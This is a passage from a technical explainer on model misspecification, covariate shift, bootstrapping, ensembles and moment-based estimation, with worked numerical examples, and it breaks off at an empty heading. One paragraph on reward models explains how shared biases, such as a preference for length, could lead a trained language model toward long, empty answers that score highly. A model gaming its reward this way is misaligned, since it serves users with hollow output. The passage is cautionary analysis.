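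White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied what happens in general. When the family does not contain the truth, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit as the data grow. For a model of p(y|x), the limit is the β that minimises

Σ p0(x) · KL(p(y|x) ‖ f(y|x; β)), summing over the inputs x

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected amount by which the output's log-probability under the true distribution exceeds its log-probability under the model. For normal noise with a fixed variance, it is proportional to the squared error, so minimising it gives least squares and the line x − 1/6. Shimodaira pointed out the consequence for covariate shift in 2000. Because the sum contains p0(x), the limit depends on how common each input was in training and can be far from the best model for p*(x).

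White also showed that the standard tests and the uncertainty statements based on them are invalid for a misspecified model, and derived more robust versions. These describe uncertainty about the limit. In this example, they would correctly show that the developer has estimated x − 1/6 very precisely, but that precision doesn't help at x = 2.

Misspecification is easier to check than covariate shift because training labels can reveal it, and White proposed several tests for it. But these tests only check the fit on the training inputs, and a small misfit takes many examples to detect. If the outputs had normal noise with variance 1, a test for curvature at the 5% significance level would need about 1,400 examples from [0, 1] to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On [1, 2], however, the same misfit would be larger than the noise.

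### When weighting helps a misspecified model

Weighting each training example by the density ratio replaces p0(x) with p*(x) in White's sum, so the fit converges to the best member of the family for deployment. Suppose the training inputs cover [0, 2] evenly and the deployment inputs cover [1, 2]. The density ratio is 2 on [1, 2] and 0 elsewhere. The unweighted fit converges to 2x − 2/3, with a deployment error of 16/180, and the weighted fit converges to 3x − 13/6, with an error of 1/180.

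With little data, the unweighted line can still be the better choice. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and there are n training examples, the expected deployment error (measured from the true curve) is about 16/180 + 50/n without weights and 1/180 + 100/n with them. The second term doubles because the weighted fit uses only half the examples. Weighting therefore gives a lower expected error only when n is above 600.

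Ge and colleagues' theorem favours unweighted maximum likelihood for well-specified models, but they also prove that this method stops working under misspecification. Weighted maximum likelihood still has a guarantee if the density ratio is bounded, and it is minimax optimal for certain worst-case kinds of misspecification.

More flexible methods have the same problem. For example, a nonparametric family of smooth functions is misspecified if the true relationship has a jump. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that in such cases kernel ridge regression converges to the family's best approximation under the input distribution that the weighted training data represent. With equal weights, this is the training distribution, and with the true density ratio, it is the deployment distribution. A badly estimated ratio gives some third distribution, on which the model may never be used. If the family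 contains the true function, the best approximation is the same under all of these distributions, which is why earlier results for well-specified nonparametric models did not need weights.

Weighting cannot fix the original example, because no training input in [0, 1] represents a deployment input in [1, 2]. Weighting also fits the model to a single deployment distribution. If the inputs later moved back to [0, 1], the line 3x − 13/6 would have an error of 241/180.

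### How the density ratio multiplies a small error

A developer who doesn't know p*(x) in advance can't calculate weights. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, ask how badly ordinary least squares can then do. They write f*(x) for the true average output at x, which they assume is the same in training and deployment, and measure a model's error by its mean squared distance from f*. Two numbers describe the problem:

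- The uniform misspecification level e. Some model in the family is within e of f* at every input.
- The density-ratio bound C. No input is more than C times as common in deployment as in training.

With unlimited data, least squares returns the model with the lowest training error. That error is at most e², because the uniformly close model achieves e² or less. The deployment error is the training average of the squared error multiplied by the density ratio, and the ratio is never above C, so

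deployment error ≤ C · training error ≤ C · e²

If e = 0.05 and C = 50, the family contains a model whose squared error is at most 0.0025 on any input distribution, but least squares may return one whose squared error in deployment is as high as 0.125. The root-mean-square error can therefore grow from 0.05 to about 0.35. With n training examples and a finite family of |F| models, the bound also includes a term of order C · log(|F|/δ)/n, where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Collecting more data shrinks this term but does not reduce C · e².

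One might hope that this bound is pessimistic, but Amortila and colleagues construct a problem that comes as close to it as desired. With the numbers above, training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and deployment inputs over [0, 0.02], so the density ratio there is 50. The output is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, so f* is 0.5 everywhere. The family contains only two models:

| Model | Prediction on [0, 0.02] | Prediction elsewhere | Training error | Deployment error |
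|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong everywhere | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00250 | 0.0025 |
| Very wrong in one place | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.00245 | 0.1225 |

Given enough data, least squares selects the second model. This is the right choice for the training distribution, where the model is perfect on 98% of inputs, but all the deployment inputs come from the other 2%. A bound on average training error limits the total error but not which inputs it occurs on.

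Some obvious repairs fail as well. One is to blend the models, which the "star algorithm" and other aggregation methods do. In the limiting case of this construction, the best blend for training uses equal parts of each, and its deployment error is

(√C + 1)² · e²/4

which is about 0.041 here and still grows in proportion to C. Another is to minimise the largest error on any training example instead of the average. That can go wrong even without a shift. If the output at some input is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, a model that correctly predicts an average of 0.25 has a largest error of 0.75 as soon as a single 1 appears. A model that predicts 0.5 has a largest error of 0.5, so the method prefers it.

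### Disagreement-based regression

Amortila and colleagues propose a different way to compare models. In the construction, the second model compensates for its large errors on [0, 0.02] by being slightly better than its rival everywhere else. Their method, disagreement-based regression, removes the small differences from the comparison:

1. For each pair of models f and g, keep only the training examples at which their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ.
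2. Add up f's squared errors on those examples, subtract g's, and divide by n.
3. For each f, find the rival g that makes this difference largest.
4. Choose the f whose largest difference is smallest.

With τ = 3e = 0.15, the method counts the difference between the two models above on [0, 0.02], where it is 0.30, and ignores it elsewhere, where it is 0.05. The first model is clearly better on [0, 0.02], so the method selects it, and the deployment error is 0.0025.

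The same reasoning works for larger families. Let f̄ be the model that is within e of the truth everywhere. Wherever another model f differs from f̄ by at least 3e, f must be at least 2e from the truth, so f̄ is better at every one of those inputs and f has nowhere to make up the loss. Wherever they differ by less than 3e, f is within 4e of the truth, which is tolerable. Errors of up to 4e contribute at most 16e² to the deployment error whatever the inputs, and the full guarantee is

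deployment error ≤ 17 · e² + a term of order C · log(|F|/δ)/n

The factor C now multiplies only the part that shrinks with more data. For e = 0.05, the limit is 0.0425 instead of 0.125. For density ratios below 17, though, the large-sample guarantee for ordinary least squares is smaller. Amortila and colleagues can reduce 17 to 10, but convergence is then slower, and they do not know the best possible factor.

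The method needs no data from deployment, but it still needs covariate shift to hold, at least for the average output at each input. It also needs C to be finite, and a larger C requires a larger training set. The theorem covers only finite families and bounded outputs, though the authors expect that these restrictions can be relaxed. Computation is a harder limitation, because the filter in the first step makes the optimisation neither smooth nor convex, and the authors say that the method does not appear to be tractable as described.

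Uniform closeness is the assumption that matters most for safety. It requires some model in the family to be good even at inputs that the training data barely cover, where a developer has the least evidence for the assumption. If she knows only that the family contains a model with a low average error in training, no method that must return a member of the family can avoid amplification, because the family might contain only the second model in the table.

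Amortila and colleagues apply their method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Covariate shift is a natural assumption here because a system that learns from a log of someone else's decisions will make different decisions and so reach different situations, but the environment still responds the same way to a given action in a given situation. In the standard guarantee for one such algorithm, the loss of reward due to misspecification grows in proportion to e · √C, where C now limits how much more often the new decisions can lead to a situation than the old ones did. Adding the disagreement filter removes the factor √C. Earlier results had shown that no method can avoid such a factor under a weaker assumption about how well the log covers new situations.

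### Whether expressive models escape the problem

Modern neural networks can represent far more than straight lines, which is why both Amodei and colleagues and Ge and colleagues suggested that expressive families might avoid misspecification. A larger family can indeed reduce e. Several findings show that models with more parameters than training examples perform better under covariate shift, and Gogolashvili and colleagues interpret this as a sign that extra capacity brings a family closer to the truth.

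A smaller e isn't enough if C is large. Reducing e from 0.05 to 0.005 leaves the bound C · e² at 0.125 if the density ratio also rises from 50 to 5,000. Ratios that large are easy to reach when many inputs shift at once.

The more serious difficulty is that a family which contains the truth also contains many other functions that fit the training data equally well. Polynomials of degree up to 11 include x², so for the earlier example they are a well-specified family. Suppose the developer has eleven training inputs, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and compares

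x² and x² + x(x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) ··· (x − 1)

The added product is zero at every training input, so both polynomials fit the data perfectly. Between the training inputs they differ by less than 0.000005, so they would score practically the same on a test with new inputs from [0, 1]. At x = 2, the first predicts 4 and the second predicts about 71.

A twelfth input would be enough to tell them apart if there were no noise, but with noise of standard deviation 0.1, it would take billions of examples from [0, 1]. The guarantee for well-specified models still holds, but the training inputs contain so little information about the highest powers of x that the guarantee is almost useless at x = 2. If the family included all continuous functions, no amount of data from [0, 1] would be enough, as with the straight and bent lines earlier.

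In practice a learning algorithm returns one function, and many algorithms would return something close to x² because they favour small coefficients or smooth curves. That bias comes from the algorithm's design, not from the data. Making the family more expressive therefore replaces the assumption that the true function has a particular form with the assumption that the algorithm's bias happens to suit the deployment inputs.

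### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Researchers at Google named this problem underspecification in a 2020 paper. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) summarises its experiments. The team trained fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. They performed almost equally well on the standard test images, but their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of images corrupted by effects such as pixelation or motion blur. The team found a similar pattern when they varied the seed in the last stage of training a larger model that had first learned from 300 million images.

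Blurring a photograph of a dog rarely changes the correct label, so this experiment comes close to pure covariate shift. The training procedure could return a model that handles blur well or one that doesn't, and the developer could not tell from the standard test which one she had.

The same pattern appeared in medical models. Models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a new type of camera than expected from their standard test scores. Models for skin conditions had similar overall accuracy but differed in accuracy for particular skin types. In language models of the time, the seed affected how much a prediction relied on associations between gender and occupation.

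These experiments are old by the standards of machine learning, and larger models might be more consistent. The best evidence comes from training language models repeatedly with different seeds, which is expensive, so it concerns models far smaller than those companies now deploy. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the fifty runs were outliers whose training went differently from the rest.

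*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much language models trained with different random seeds disagree about the next token (a word or part of a word). The models first became more alike during training, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, and did so faster the larger they were, but the smaller ones never did. This supports the defenders of expressive models, since it suggests that the seed matters less once a model is large enough.

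However, models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than on infrequent tokens and content words. This is a problem under covariate shift, because a shift makes some rare inputs common, and average agreement on ordinary text mostly reflects agreement on frequent tokens.

Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it seems. With enough data from [0, 1], every straight-line fit in the earlier example converges to x − 1/6, so they all make the same errors on [1, 2].

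Models with similar scores can disagree on individual cases even without a shift. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates this with two fine-tuned copies of one language model, each 60% accurate, whose individual predictions overlap on only 20% of cases. This is the smallest possible overlap, since two models with 60% accuracy must both be right on at least 20% of cases. An experiment with one seed cannot reveal underspecification, and the paper cites a review of 85 papers on language processing in which 24 used a single fixed seed.

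### Generative models and unlabelled data

The models so far describe only p(y|x). A generative model describes the whole distribution p(x, y). Summing p(x, y) over the outputs gives p(x), the distribution of the inputs, so the model can also learn from unlabelled inputs. This appeals to a developer who has thousands of unlabelled deployment inputs and only a few labels. But learning from labelled and unlabelled data together, called semi-supervised learning, is fragile in the way Amodei and colleagues warned of.

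Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, explain the fragility by applying White's result. Let λ be the share of examples that have labels, and θ the model's parameters. As the data grow, maximum likelihood converges to the θ that maximises

λ · E[log p(x, y|θ)] + (1 − λ) · E[log p(x|θ)]

The first expectation measures how well the model fits the inputs and labels together, while the second measures only how well it fits the inputs. If the model is correct, the true θ maximises both, and unlabelled data make the estimate more precise. If the model is wrong, different values of θ generally maximise the two expectations, and adding unlabelled data moves the estimate from the first value towards the second. The model then describes the inputs better but may classify them worse.

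In the warning-light example, suppose covariate shift holds in deployment, but the developer uses a generative model that assumes label shift. She keeps the training figures for how often the light is on, 75% for faulty machines and 12.5% for sound ones, and estimates only q, the share of machines with a fault. She would get the correct value, q = 0.45, from labelled deployment cases alone, but q = 0.2 from unlabelled cases alone, as in the earlier label-shift calculation.

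| Deployment data | Limit for q | Estimated chance of a fault when the light is off |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases only | 0.45 | 19% |
| 1% labelled, 99% unlabelled | 0.21 | 7% |
| True value | 0.45 | 30% |

Suppose the operator inspects every machine whose estimated chance of a fault is above 10%. Using the model fitted to labelled cases, she inspects the machines with unlit lights, as she should. After adding 99 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, she skips those machines.

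Cozman and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on the Adult database, a standard set of census records. This type of classifier assumes the inputs are independent of each other within each class. Adding unlabelled records improved the classifier when there were only 30 labelled ones, but made it worse when the labelled set was larger.

Such results would occur even with a perfect fitting algorithm, because the theorem concerns the exact maximum, although some colleagues blamed them on numerical errors. Others found the results unsurprising, since anything can happen when a model is wrong. Cozman and colleagues answer that additional labelled data almost always help, even though every classifier is an inexact model of reality. The danger is specific to unlabelled data, and *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Cozman and Cohen, 2006) is a later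 book chapter about it.

The usual measures of uncertainty don't detect this problem. More data, labelled or unlabelled, reduce the variance of the estimate even when the model is wrong, so the developer's standard errors would shrink while her classifier got worse. A better check is to fit the model with and without the unlabelled inputs and compare both versions on held-out labels from deployment, if she can spare any.

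A model of p(y|x) alone, such as logistic regression, avoids this danger because unlabelled inputs do not affect its maximum likelihood fit. For the same reason, it cannot learn anything from them about deployment.

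## What bootstrapping and ensembles measure

If a model family is well specified and covariate shift holds, the only remaining problem is that a finite training set gives an imprecise estimate. The bootstrap measures that imprecision. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues hoped it might also help estimate how well neural networks perform on data unlike their training data.

### Resampling step by step

The bootstrap treats the training set as if it were the whole population and samples from it repeatedly:

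1. Draw n examples at random from the n training examples, putting each one back before the next draw. Some examples will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Fit the model to the resampled training set.
3. Record the new model's prediction at the input of interest.
4. Repeat these steps many times, perhaps 1,000. The standard deviation of the recorded predictions estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a rough 95% interval.

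Ideally the developer would collect 1,000 new training sets and see how much the fitted model varied. She can't do that, so she treats her one sample as the population and draws new training sets from it. In simple problems with enough data, the models fitted to these resampled sets vary around the original fit in nearly the same way as the original fit varies around the one that unlimited data would give.

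This version is called the pairs bootstrap because it resamples inputs and outputs together. The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs fixed and creates each new output by taking the original fit's prediction and adding one of that fit's errors, chosen at random. Unlike the pairs bootstrap, it assumes that the family contains the function that gives the true average output at every input.

Neither version needs a formula for the standard error, which makes the method attractive for neural networks. But Amodei and colleagues were unsure whether it would work on networks. One possible problem is that training a network can produce many different solutions, whereas the usual theory assumes a single best fit.

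### Three sources of error

Let g0(x) and g*(x) be the true average outputs at input x in training and deployment. Let f̂(x) be the fitted model's prediction, and f∞(x) the prediction it would approach with unlimited training data. The error in deployment is then

g*(x) − f̂(x) = [g*(x) − g0(x)] + [g0(x) − f∞(x)] + [f∞(x) − f̂(x)]

The three brackets are:

- g*(x) − g0(x), the change in the relationship between input and output, which is zero under covariate shift.
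- g0(x) − f∞(x), the error from a wrong model family, which is zero if the family is well specified and the training data determine its parameters.
- f∞(x) − f̂(x), the error from having only a finite sample.

The bootstrap estimates only the error from finite data. Every resampled model comes from the same family and the same training examples, so all of them share the other two errors.

The straight line fitted to y = x² on [0, 1] shows how large the shared errors can be. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The fitted line is close to x − 1/6, and the standard error of its prediction at x = 2 is about 0.02. The bootstrap would estimate this standard error correctly and give a 95% interval of roughly 1.79 to 1.88. The true average output at x = 2 is 4, so the prediction is off by about 2.2, or 95 standard errors. With 100,000 examples, the standard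 error would fall to about 0.002, but the prediction would still be off by about 2.2.

The table compares the line with a quadratic, which is a well-specified family here. In the last row, the relationship changes so that every output is 1 higher in deployment.

| Fitted family | True average output in deployment | Standard error at x = 2 | Typical error at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | x² | 0.09 | 0.09 |
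| Straight line | x² | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| Quadratic | x² + 1 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

The standard error is a good guide only in the first row. It is about four times larger for the correct family than for the wrong one, because a quadratic has an extra parameter to estimate. A developer who chose the family whose predictions varied least would wrongly choose the straight line. A test for curvature on the same training data would easily reveal this mistake, but the bootstrap does not include such a test.

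The bootstrap standard error also doesn't reflect a change in the relationship between warning lights and faults. With 1,000 training cases, the standard error of the 30% fault rate for unlit machines is about 2 percentage points. If a wiring fault raises that rate to 50% in deployment, the bootstrap standard error is still about 2 points.

### Too many parameters for the data

The bootstrap can also fail to measure the error from finite data. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, studied linear regression in a favourable setting, where the linear model was correct, there was no shift, and the goal was only a good 95% confidence interval for a single coefficient. They simulated 500 examples and varied the number of inputs.

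The residual bootstrap's intervals were too narrow. Its 95% intervals for least squares missed the true coefficient 10–15% of the time with 150 inputs and about 20% of the time with 250. A regression with many coefficients fits part of the noise, so its residuals are smaller than the real noise. With p inputs and n examples, the variance of the residuals is about 1 − p/n times the true noise variance, or about half of it with 250 inputs and 500 examples.

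With 250 inputs, the pairs bootstrap instead gave intervals that were 80% wider than necessary and almost always contained the true value. Once p exceeds about 63% of n, a resampled training set usually contains fewer distinct examples than there are coefficients, so least squares no longer has a unique solution.

For least squares, a standard correction to the residuals fixed the narrow intervals. El Karoui and Purdom also found resampling weights that fixed the wide ones, but calculating the weights requires knowing the input distribution in detail. They conclude that it may be hard to find a bootstrap method that works for high-dimensional problems in general. Their analysis covers only regressions with fewer coefficients than examples. Neural networks often have more parameters than examples, so there is little reason to expect the ordinary bootstrap to be accurate for them.

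### Neural networks that vary without resampling

Amodei and colleagues had in mind the neural network research in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016). A DQN, or deep Q-network, learns to play video games by estimating how much future reward each action will bring. The bootstrapped version has one shared network with ten separate output layers, called heads, and each head is supposed to learn from its own resampled portion of the experience. At the start of each game, the system picks a head at random and follows its estimates until the game ends. Heads tend to disagree about actions the system has rarely tried, so switching heads between games leads it to explore those actions.

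Across 49 Atari games, this system reached human performance 30% faster on average than an ordinary DQN. But every head in those experiments learned from all of the data, so there was no resampling. Osband and colleagues had found that performance was similar whatever share of the data each head received, which they called strange, so they used all of it to save computation. The heads differed because they started from different random parameters and each learned from its own estimates of future reward. The researchers warned that random starting parameters would not always provide enough variety.

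Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, dropped resampling altogether. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, five by default, each trained on the full dataset with different random starting parameters and a different order of examples. For classification, the ensemble averages the networks' predicted probabilities. For regression, each network m predicts an average output μₘ(x) and a noise variance σₘ²(x), and the ensemble's total variance is

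average of σₘ²(x) + variance of μₘ(x) across the networks

The average of σₘ²(x) represents noise in the output itself, while the variance of μₘ(x) measures disagreement between the networks.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had also tried resampling, but it made the results worse. They suggested that this was because each network was then trained on only 63% of the distinct examples. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) reported a similar result in simulations based on eight datasets, where prediction errors were between 3% and almost 40% larger for an ordinary bootstrap than for a deep ensemble.

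The loss of distinct examples does not seem to be the whole explanation. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for it and still found no benefit from bootstrapping over simpler methods. They questioned whether randomising the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) argues that this result applies to small ensembles and problems with little noise. It proves that in a linear model, an ensemble can reproduce the exact Bayesian uncertainty if it combines bootstrapping with a random prior function for each member. Prior functions alone are generally not enough when the outputs are noisy.

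The members of a deep ensemble are all trained on the same examples, without resampling, so their disagreement measures how much random choices in training affect the predictions. It doesn't directly measure how the model would vary with a different sample. The disagreement can reveal underspecification, as it did with Google's fifty image classifiers.

Training an ensemble from random starting parameters can't show that a straight line is the wrong model family, because least squares has only one solution, so every member would be the same line.

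### Measuring uncertainty under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test of these methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained image classifiers on the standard datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then evaluated them on test images altered by 16 types of corruption, each at five levels of intensity. Like the blurring of Google's photographs, these corruptions are close to pure covariate shift.

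They measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 predictions, about 80 of them should be right. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The upper quartile is the gap that a quarter of the corrupted versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
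|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network, confidence rescaled on held-out data | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout (average over random partial networks) | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Ensembles did best under strong shift, and five members gave most of the benefit. Rescaling the confidence worked well on ordinary test images but much less well on heavily corrupted ones, because the correction that suited the training distribution no longer applied. Uncertainty estimates got worse for every method, including ensembles, as the shift grew.

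The results were weaker when the shift was not purely in the inputs. Ovadia and colleagues took a dataset of online advertisements and replaced some category labels in the inputs with random ones. This changes p(y|x), because a category that used to predict clicks may now be there by chance. The ensemble's median calibration gap was 10.0 points, compared with 9.7 for a single network, although its probabilities were still better on an overall measure of accuracy.

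They also trained models to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even the best method, an ensemble, was right less than 65% of the time when it was at least 90% confident. No member of the ensemble could classify the unfamiliar bacteria correctly, and the members often gave the same wrong answer.

Natural shifts can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) trained ten decision-tree models with different seeds on weather data from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April. They then tested them on snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July. The ensemble predicted the type of precipitation with 68.2% accuracy on new data from the training climates and seasons, but 46.7% on the shifted data. A single model's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 44.5%.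 The ensemble was about two percentage points more accurate than the single model on both datasets, but the shift lowered the accuracy of both by more than 20 points.

Ensembles may gain partly from being larger. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found that a single larger network could match a deep ensemble's uncertainty estimates and robustness to shift. An ensemble's performance on shifted data also depended strongly on its performance on ordinary data, so it had no robustness beyond its better accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues had concluded the opposite, because doubling the number of filters in their networks brought no improvement under medium or strong shift. The results may be compatible, because Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy, and doubling the filters may not have been enough to match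 the ensemble's accuracy.

### Bayesian averaging and unused inputs

Bayesian model averaging looks like a more principled way to account for uncertainty. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's parameters w, and updates it with the training data D to get the posterior, p(w|D). It then averages the predictions of all possible parameter settings according to their posterior probability:

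p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) · p(w|D) dw

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned that even exact Bayesian averaging may not be robust under shift if the model family is wrong. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that it can also fail when the family contains a good model. They used a slow but accurate method to sample from the posterior and compared the average with ordinary training, which looks for the single most probable parameter setting. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, Bayesian averaging was more than five percentage points more accurate. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single setting.

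In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black (value 0) in every image. Any weight multiplied by such a pixel has no effect on the training predictions, so its posterior distribution is the same as its prior.

Suppose a unit in the network outputs max(0, w · x), where x is the corner pixel and the prior for w is N(0, 1). If noise turns the pixel white in deployment, x becomes 1 and the average output over the prior is about 0.4. The most probable value of w is 0, so ordinary training gives an output of 0 and the noise has no effect. With many such pixels, Bayesian averaging passes a lot of noise to the rest of the network.

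Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem arises whenever some combination of the inputs is constant in training but varies in deployment. On digits with changed brightness or added fog, one type of Bayesian network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

Ordinary training succeeds here because it ignores the corner pixels, which are irrelevant in these tests. If they carried useful information in deployment, ignoring them would be a mistake that the training data could not reveal. As a remedy, the researchers propose a prior that keeps weights small along directions in which the training inputs do not vary. It improves robustness to this kind of noise by assuming that those directions do not matter.

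### Why larger models may disagree less

Most of the experiments above used networks far smaller than current language models, and disagreement may become less informative as models grow. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) reports that estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce, can collapse in larger models. He suggests that a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones.

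Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces the random differences between ensemble members but not any error the networks all share. If independently trained networks give predictions with variance v, averages of k such networks have variance v/k. An ensemble whose members each average 25 networks would therefore have one fifth the standard deviation of an ensemble of single networks.

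The larger language models that Fehlauer and colleagues saw converge may have learned some of the same mistakes from the same text. Fine-tuning several copies of one model takes less compute than training several models from scratch, but it leaves out any variation that separate training runs would have produced.

Shared mistakes matter especially for reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a language model's answers. Developers use these predictions to train the language model, which changes its answers and so shifts the reward model's inputs. Suppose people tend to rate longer answers higher. Several reward models trained on those ratings could all learn to favour length and give similarly high scores to a long, empty answer. Training the language model to score well on all of them would then encourage such answers.

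### What disagreement can prove

Suppose M models make predictions f₁, …, f_M at some input, f̄ is their average, and t is the correct value. Then, whatever t is,

average of (fₘ − t)² = (f̄ − t)² + average of (fₘ − f̄)²

The last term is the variance between the models, which a developer can calculate without labels. The models' average squared error can't be smaller than this variance, so if the models disagree strongly, at least some of them are wrong. This holds even if p(y|x) has changed. In classification, if only one label can be correct and six of ten models give one label while four give another, at least four models are wrong.

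Agreement provides no such guarantee, because the error of the average, (f̄ − t)², can be any size. For the straight line at x = 2, the variance between bootstrap fits is about 0.0005, while the squared error of their average is about 4.7. To infer accuracy from agreement, a developer needs some reason to believe the models' errors are independent, and she has little when the models are trained on the same data.

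Disagreement is most useful for deciding which predictions a person should check. Malinin and colleagues evaluate uncertainty estimates for this use by replacing the least certain predictions with correct answers and measuring how quickly the overall error falls. The estimates only need to be higher, on average, where the model makes larger mistakes, so they can be useful here without being accurate error rates.

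A developer who checks only the predictions on which the models disagree most will miss mistakes on which they all agree. If she has time for 100 checks a day, she could check the 80 inputs with the most disagreement and 20 inputs chosen at random. The random checks will find fewer mistakes per check, but they can reveal shared errors and give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate.

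## Models that specify only part of the distribution

Bootstrapping and ensembles still assume that the model family is right and that p(y|x) stays the same in deployment. Partially specified models are meant to weaken both assumptions by specifying only a few features of the distribution.

### A straight line with unspecified noise

In symbols, the linear example from Amodei and colleagues is

y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + v, with E[v|x] = 0

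Here ⟨w*, x⟩ is the sum of the entries of x, each multiplied by its coefficient in w*, and v is noise that has mean zero at every x.

These assumptions are enough to identify w*. Multiplying the equation by x and averaging gives

E[xy] = E[xxᵀ] · w*

because E[xv] = E[x · E[v|x]] = 0. The developer can estimate both averages from training data and solve for w*, provided that no input is an exact linear combination of the others.

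The same w* also has the lowest squared error under every input distribution. For any other coefficients w,

E[(y − ⟨w, x⟩)²] = E[v²] + E[⟨w* − w, x⟩²]

The cross term disappears because v averages zero at each x. The first term on the right does not depend on w, and the second is never negative, so no change in p(x) can make another w better.

This guarantee still holds under some violations of covariate shift, but the developer then knows only which line is best, not how well it will perform. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 in training and 3 in deployment. Then p(y|x) has changed at every input, but w* is still the best choice. Its expected squared error rises from 1 to 9, and a 95% prediction interval based on the training noise would contain just under half of the deployment outputs.

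### What the condition on the noise assumes

Assuming that the noise v satisfies E[v|x] = 0 is equivalent to assuming that E[y|x] = ⟨w*, x⟩. The average output must be an exactly linear function of the inputs, so the model of the average still has to be well specified. The same w* must also hold in deployment. As with covariate shift, unlabelled inputs cannot confirm this.

Assuming that the average of y at each x stays the same is weaker than assuming covariate shift when a model predicts a quantity such as temperature or price, but not when it predicts a class label. If y is 0 or 1, its average at x is the probability that y = 1, which determines p(y|x) completely. The same is true of several classes if each has its own 0-or-1 variable.

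The condition E[xv] = 0 looks similar but is much weaker. It requires only that the noise be uncorrelated with the inputs. Every least-squares fit satisfies it on its training distribution, because least squares sets the derivative of the expected squared error, −2 · E[x(y − ⟨w, x⟩)], to zero. The line fitted earlier to y = x² meets the condition on [0, 1], where its errors average zero, but on [1, 2] they average 1.

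The stronger condition implies that E[h(x) · v] = 0 for every function h. One such function is x · p*(x)/p0(x), which turns the training average into the deployment average of xv. Each deployment distribution therefore needs its own condition, and E[xv] = 0 in training covers only the case where p*(x) = p0(x).

### Estimating from moment conditions

The generalized method of moments, or GMM, extends this reasoning to other models. Hansen (1982), in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, studied estimators that bring the sample versions of such conditions close to zero, and proved that they converge to the right answer under stated assumptions. The method works as follows:

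1. Write down moment conditions E[g(x, y; θ)] = 0 that should hold at the true parameters θ.
2. For any candidate θ, average g over the data to get ḡ(θ).
3. Choose the θ that minimises ḡ(θ)ᵀ W ḡ(θ), where the matrix W sets the weight of each condition.

With as many conditions as parameters, some θ usually makes every average exactly zero, so the weights do not matter. If there are more conditions, the averages usually cannot all be zero at once. The estimate is then most precise in large samples when W is the inverse of the conditions' covariance matrix, which gives noisy conditions less weight.

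The surplus conditions also make it possible to test whether all the conditions are true. If they are, and W is the most precise choice, the sample size times the minimised value approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of conditions minus the number of parameters. With three conditions and two parameters, a product above 3.84 rejects the conditions at the 5% level. This overidentification test can show that at least one condition is false, but not which one. Passing the test does not show that all the conditions are true.

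In a 2015 interview with the Minneapolis Fed, Hansen said that GMM lets a researcher "do something without having to do everything simultaneously." He considered this useful for initial investigation, and added that models for policy have to specify many of the missing details.

### Instrumental variables

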